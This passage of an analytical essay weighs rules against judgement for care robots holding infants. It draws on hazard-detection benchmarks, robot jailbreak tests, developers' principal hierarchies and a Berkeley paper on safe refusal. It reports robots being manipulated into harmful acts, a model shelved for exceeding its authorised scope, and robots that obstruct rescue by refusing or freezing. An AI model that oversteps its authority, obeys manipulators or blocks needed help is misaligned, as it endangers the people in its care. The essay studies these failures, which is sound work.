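Models do best when someone describes the scene to them in words. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% accuracy when Jindal and colleagues asked them to pick the likely injury from four choices. They did worse at predicting what an action would do. The top score was 74% for whether an action would reduce, remove or increase the risk, and 66% for how serious the remaining risk would be. The robot has to make this harder kind of prediction when the doctor wants to drive a limp baby to hospital.

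A robot has to work from its cameras, and the models did even worse on video. Accuracy at recognising the risk fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell less, and its estimate of the last moment for a useful intervention was, on average, within 0.75 seconds of people's estimates. That is impressive, and accurate enough for a choking baby, who has minutes, but perhaps not for one rolling off a table.

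Pu and colleagues give a model 100 points if it warns after the danger becomes visible but at least a fifth of a second before it becomes unavoidable, and fewer if it warns later. The best model averaged 28.42 points. Its main error was warning too early, which it did in 54% of the videos. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 67%. A care robot that treated such a warning as an emergency would set aside the parents' rule while the baby was safe.

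As with the infant tags in maternity wards, most alarms will be false if real danger is rare. The best system that Lu and colleagues tested was their own, which detected 91% of the dangers and wrongly flagged 13% of the safe scenes. If one household scene in 100 were dangerous (an invented figure), then in 10,000 scenes the system would catch about 91 of the 100 dangers and raise about 1,300 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 15 would be real. The true ratio might be better, because many of the safe pictures are deliberate near-copies of dangerous ones and so are harder to judge than an ordinary kitchen. Even so, this is poor accuracy for a robot that is allowed to break a rule whenever it detects danger.

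The models also often gave the wrong reason. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 87% of the dangerous scenes, but its explanation matched the actual danger in only 61%. This is a problem for referral, because a mother on the phone would base her decision on the robot's explanation.

All these scores are somewhat out of date. Developers have since released several newer generations of models, and some would probably do much better.

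### Talking a robot round

Recent tests come closer to measuring misplaced trust. On 10 November Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark of how well robots resist attempts to manipulate them into breaking their rules, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). Google reported that its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of the time, which is a very good result, although it is the developer's own figure.

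A low success rate per attempt may be less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If a violent father made one attempt a week, each with an independent 0.5% chance of success, his chance of succeeding at least once in a year would be 1 − 0.995^52, or about 23%. In practice, his attempts wouldn't be independent, and they might be better or worse than those in the benchmark.

A robot could also resist every jailbreak, or attempt to make it do something it should refuse, and still believe a woman who poses as a paramedic. The robot should perhaps grant her request if she is telling the truth.

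Google's newest robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, turns what a robot sees and is told into movement. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) lists safer operation in unstructured surroundings among its aims. Google trained the model to notice babies, according to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, which relays a story from the British newspaper Metro. The same story describes earlier tests by the group Robocurve, including one in which a robot received a dangerous order with a baby doll within reach. The robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of tests, and in 88% when the testers blurred the camera images.

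Those tests measured obedience to harmful orders, which does not exactly match any of the three errors. The blurring should still worry anyone designing a care robot, because smoke also blurs camera images.

Written rules seem to help models resist bad instructions. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model recall decisions that machines face in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and turn them into questions. One question is whether the computer HAL 9000 should let an astronaut back into his ship. On 264 answers that people had labelled, the model agreed with people 79.4% of the time. Instructions designed to corrupt the model reduced agreement to 23.3%. With a "constitution", here a list of rules in plain language, agreement rose to 95.8% without the corrupting instructions and 92.3% with them.

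The benchmark keeps only answers on which people agreed, however, so it leaves out the hard cases. Even McCarthy's fictional committee disagreed about R781.

### Going beyond its authority

A robot that asks for help when it is unsure is less likely to overstep. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a test that covers how a robot's planning model handles uncertainty. According to Clubic's *Google dévoile Gemini Robotics ER‑2, son IA qui fait collaborer plusieurs robots*, it measures whether a robot refuses a dangerous action and asks a human for help instead of improvising. Of the tests described here, this comes closest to what supporters of referral want. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes the model released with the test as the company's safest, with significant gains in following safety instructions and in safety near people, but these are again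 the developer's own claims.

Evidence from software is more worrying. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The case is only an analogy for a household robot, and it gives no error rate that a designer could use. But OpenAI evidently thought the fault serious enough to hold the model back, despite commercial reasons to release it.

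The case also gives reason to doubt that overstepping will disappear as models become more capable. A weak model often stays within its authority because it can't find a way to exceed it. A robot that can open doors, use a phone and carry a child has more ways to overstep than one that can only watch the child.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally favours judgement over fixed rules. It explains values and the reasons for them and leaves the model to apply them, because rules can't anticipate every situation and can do harm when followed in cases where they don't serve their purpose.

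The constitution also says that firm rules work better when mistakes would be very serious, when the model's judgement may not be robust enough, and when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. Handing a baby to a stranger meets all three conditions, so a parent could accept Anthropic's whole argument for judgement and still want a rule about handovers.

Anthropic calls the parties whose instructions Claude acts on *principals*. These are Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude, and the users. Claude should treat instructions from anyone else as information, not orders, though it should still consider that person's welfare. It should also treat appeals to special authority or urgency with some scepticism.

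Captain Farrel is not a principal under the constitution. His demand is evidence that the police are worried about Travis, but it doesn't oblige the robot to hand the child over. The constitution favours raising concerns, suggesting alternatives or declining over drastic action on the model's own initiative. A robot that followed it would probably keep hold of Travis and offer the captain another plan, as in Mirsky's mediation step.

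The constitution's provision on risk to life is fairly narrow. When a life is at risk, Claude should point users to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever a business has instructed. This would support telling someone to call an ambulance, but it doesn't authorise handing over the infant. It also protects users, which leaves out Travis. The user is his mother, who banned the call to Child Welfare.

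The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on rank. Its *chain of command* puts OpenAI's rules above the instructions of developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions above those of users. Text that a model reads in a document or gets from a tool has no authority by default. Under the Spec, models should also keep within an agreed scope when they act on their own, and should not take it upon themselves to enforce law or morality.

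Farrel's rank then depends on who counts as a user. In a chat, the user is normally whoever is typing, but on a street several people may talk to the robot at once. If everyone who speaks to it counts, Farrel ranks equally with the mother, and so would a kidnapper. If only the mother counts, Farrel's words have no authority. The robot's maker could avoid the problem with a developer's rule that only listed people may take the child, which Farrel couldn't override in either case. The ban on enforcing morality would also stop the robot from deciding by itself to remove Travis from a neglectful mother.

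Neither company wrote its text mainly for robots. Anthropic does warn that refusing has downsides, but a chatbot that refuses a request isn't physically holding an infant, as a care robot may be.

### Refusing with a child in its arms

Tsai and colleagues at Berkeley insist that a robot must stay safe while it refuses or stops, and they work out what this requires in an October 2026 position paper. They use the term *safe non-completion* for a task that fails without anyone getting hurt. In McCarthy's story, R781 roughly achieves this by refusing the handover and keeping Travis warm and asleep.

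They require a protection to be both *valid* and *viable*. It is valid while the rule in force still protects what it is meant to protect, given the present facts and what has happened before. It is viable while the robot can still follow it safely. The rule against handing the baby to strangers is valid while he is well, but once he stops breathing, it no longer protects him from the greatest danger.

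The chance of a safe rescue can disappear without anyone noticing. Suppose a robot on the second floor refuses to give a baby to a neighbour while smoke is rising from below. The baby is breathing normally, so each refusal looks safe. Five minutes later the robot concludes that the neighbour should take the baby, but by then nobody can use the stairs. The robot should have checked earlier whether another refusal would leave no safe way out.

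Stopping can also do harm. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. A controller that took the liquid into account stopped the arm in 0.87 seconds, with a tilt of 5.3 degrees. A baby is harder to carry than water because he wriggles and, when very young, can't support his own head. If a visitor grabs the baby's foot, the robot may hurt the baby by pulling away or by freezing.

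According to Clubic, a robot using Google's new planning model stops moving when a person enters its work area and waits for the area to clear. That is a sensible precaution in a warehouse, but a robot that did the same while holding a baby would stop when a paramedic approached and stay still for as long as she tried to help.

The Berkeley researchers also discuss who may change a protection. A homeowner's restriction, a guest's request and a warning label can all reach a robot as words, but they shouldn't carry equal authority. The researchers propose giving the robot its protections separately from its tasks, with a record of who set each one and how far it may change. Something outside the model would check any change, much as AuthGuard-R does for permissions. A guest could ask the robot to fetch a book but couldn't reopen a room that the owner had closed, and an authorised exception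 for one room wouldn't change any other restriction.

Under the approach Tsai and colleagues describe, a robot's observations could show that a restriction no longer applies, but the restriction stays if the evidence is missing. Their example is a cloth that may still have wet paint on it, where such caution does no harm. With a baby, it could bring back R781's problem, because the robot would hold on to him until it had proof about the paramedic. Parents can prevent this by saying in advance what ends the restriction, but this again relies on a written exception. Tsai and colleagues report no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether a robot could keep track of restrictions and the evidence for ending them in a real house.

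### Would better models settle it?

Supporters of machine judgement can reply that these problems are temporary because the technology is young. Jindal and colleagues trained one model on only 200 extra examples, and it then broke its physical limits less often than any of the major models they tested. Better training and faster computers seem likely to solve most of the problem of recognising danger on video.

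This reply is convincing about obstruction, which often happens because the robot fails to notice the emergency. It is less convincing about misplaced trust, because even a robot with perfect eyesight couldn't see whether a calm woman in uniform was lying. Tsai and colleagues answer a similar objection by pointing out that any robot will sometimes face a task it can't do. A robot that can't deliver a hot drink should still be able to put it down away from people. Likewise, a robot that can't tell whether a visitor is a doctor should still be able to lay the baby somewhere safe and let her examine him.

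The low scores are a problem for rules too. If the robot doesn't detect that the baby has stopped breathing, the exception for that emergency never applies, and if it raises a false alarm, the exception lets in a stranger for no reason. The advantage of a written exception is that its author can base it on something easy to measure. A dedicated breathing sensor may be much more reliable than a general model's judgement that the baby looks unwell.

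The ASIMOV results also suggest that rules and judgement can be combined. The 84.3% came from a model using rules that software had written from images and injury reports. It beat both the same kind of model without rules and rules written by people. The method included finding cases where a rule gave the wrong answer and amending the rule, which raised one set of rules from 68.7% to 80.6%. Sermanet and colleagues also found that long, detailed rules held up better when the underlying model was compromised, while short, general ones depended more on the model being well aligned.

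A model that interprets written rules seems to do better than one left to its own judgement, but it still disagreed with people about one time in six. That rate of disagreement might be tolerable when a robot is deciding where to put a chainsaw, but not when it is deciding who may take an infant.

A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. The Berkeley paper recommends keeping a scene the same and changing one relevant fact, and researchers could do this with a weighted doll that simulates breathing. The doll would breathe normally in some trials and stop breathing in others. The visitor would sometimes be a real paramedic and sometimes an actor, and the researchers would count misplaced trust, obstruction and overstepping separately.

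Tests in which actors play impostors would need many trials. If a robot made no mistakes in 300 trials of one kind, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. The actors should read the exceptions in the robot's rules beforehand, since real impostors could do the same.
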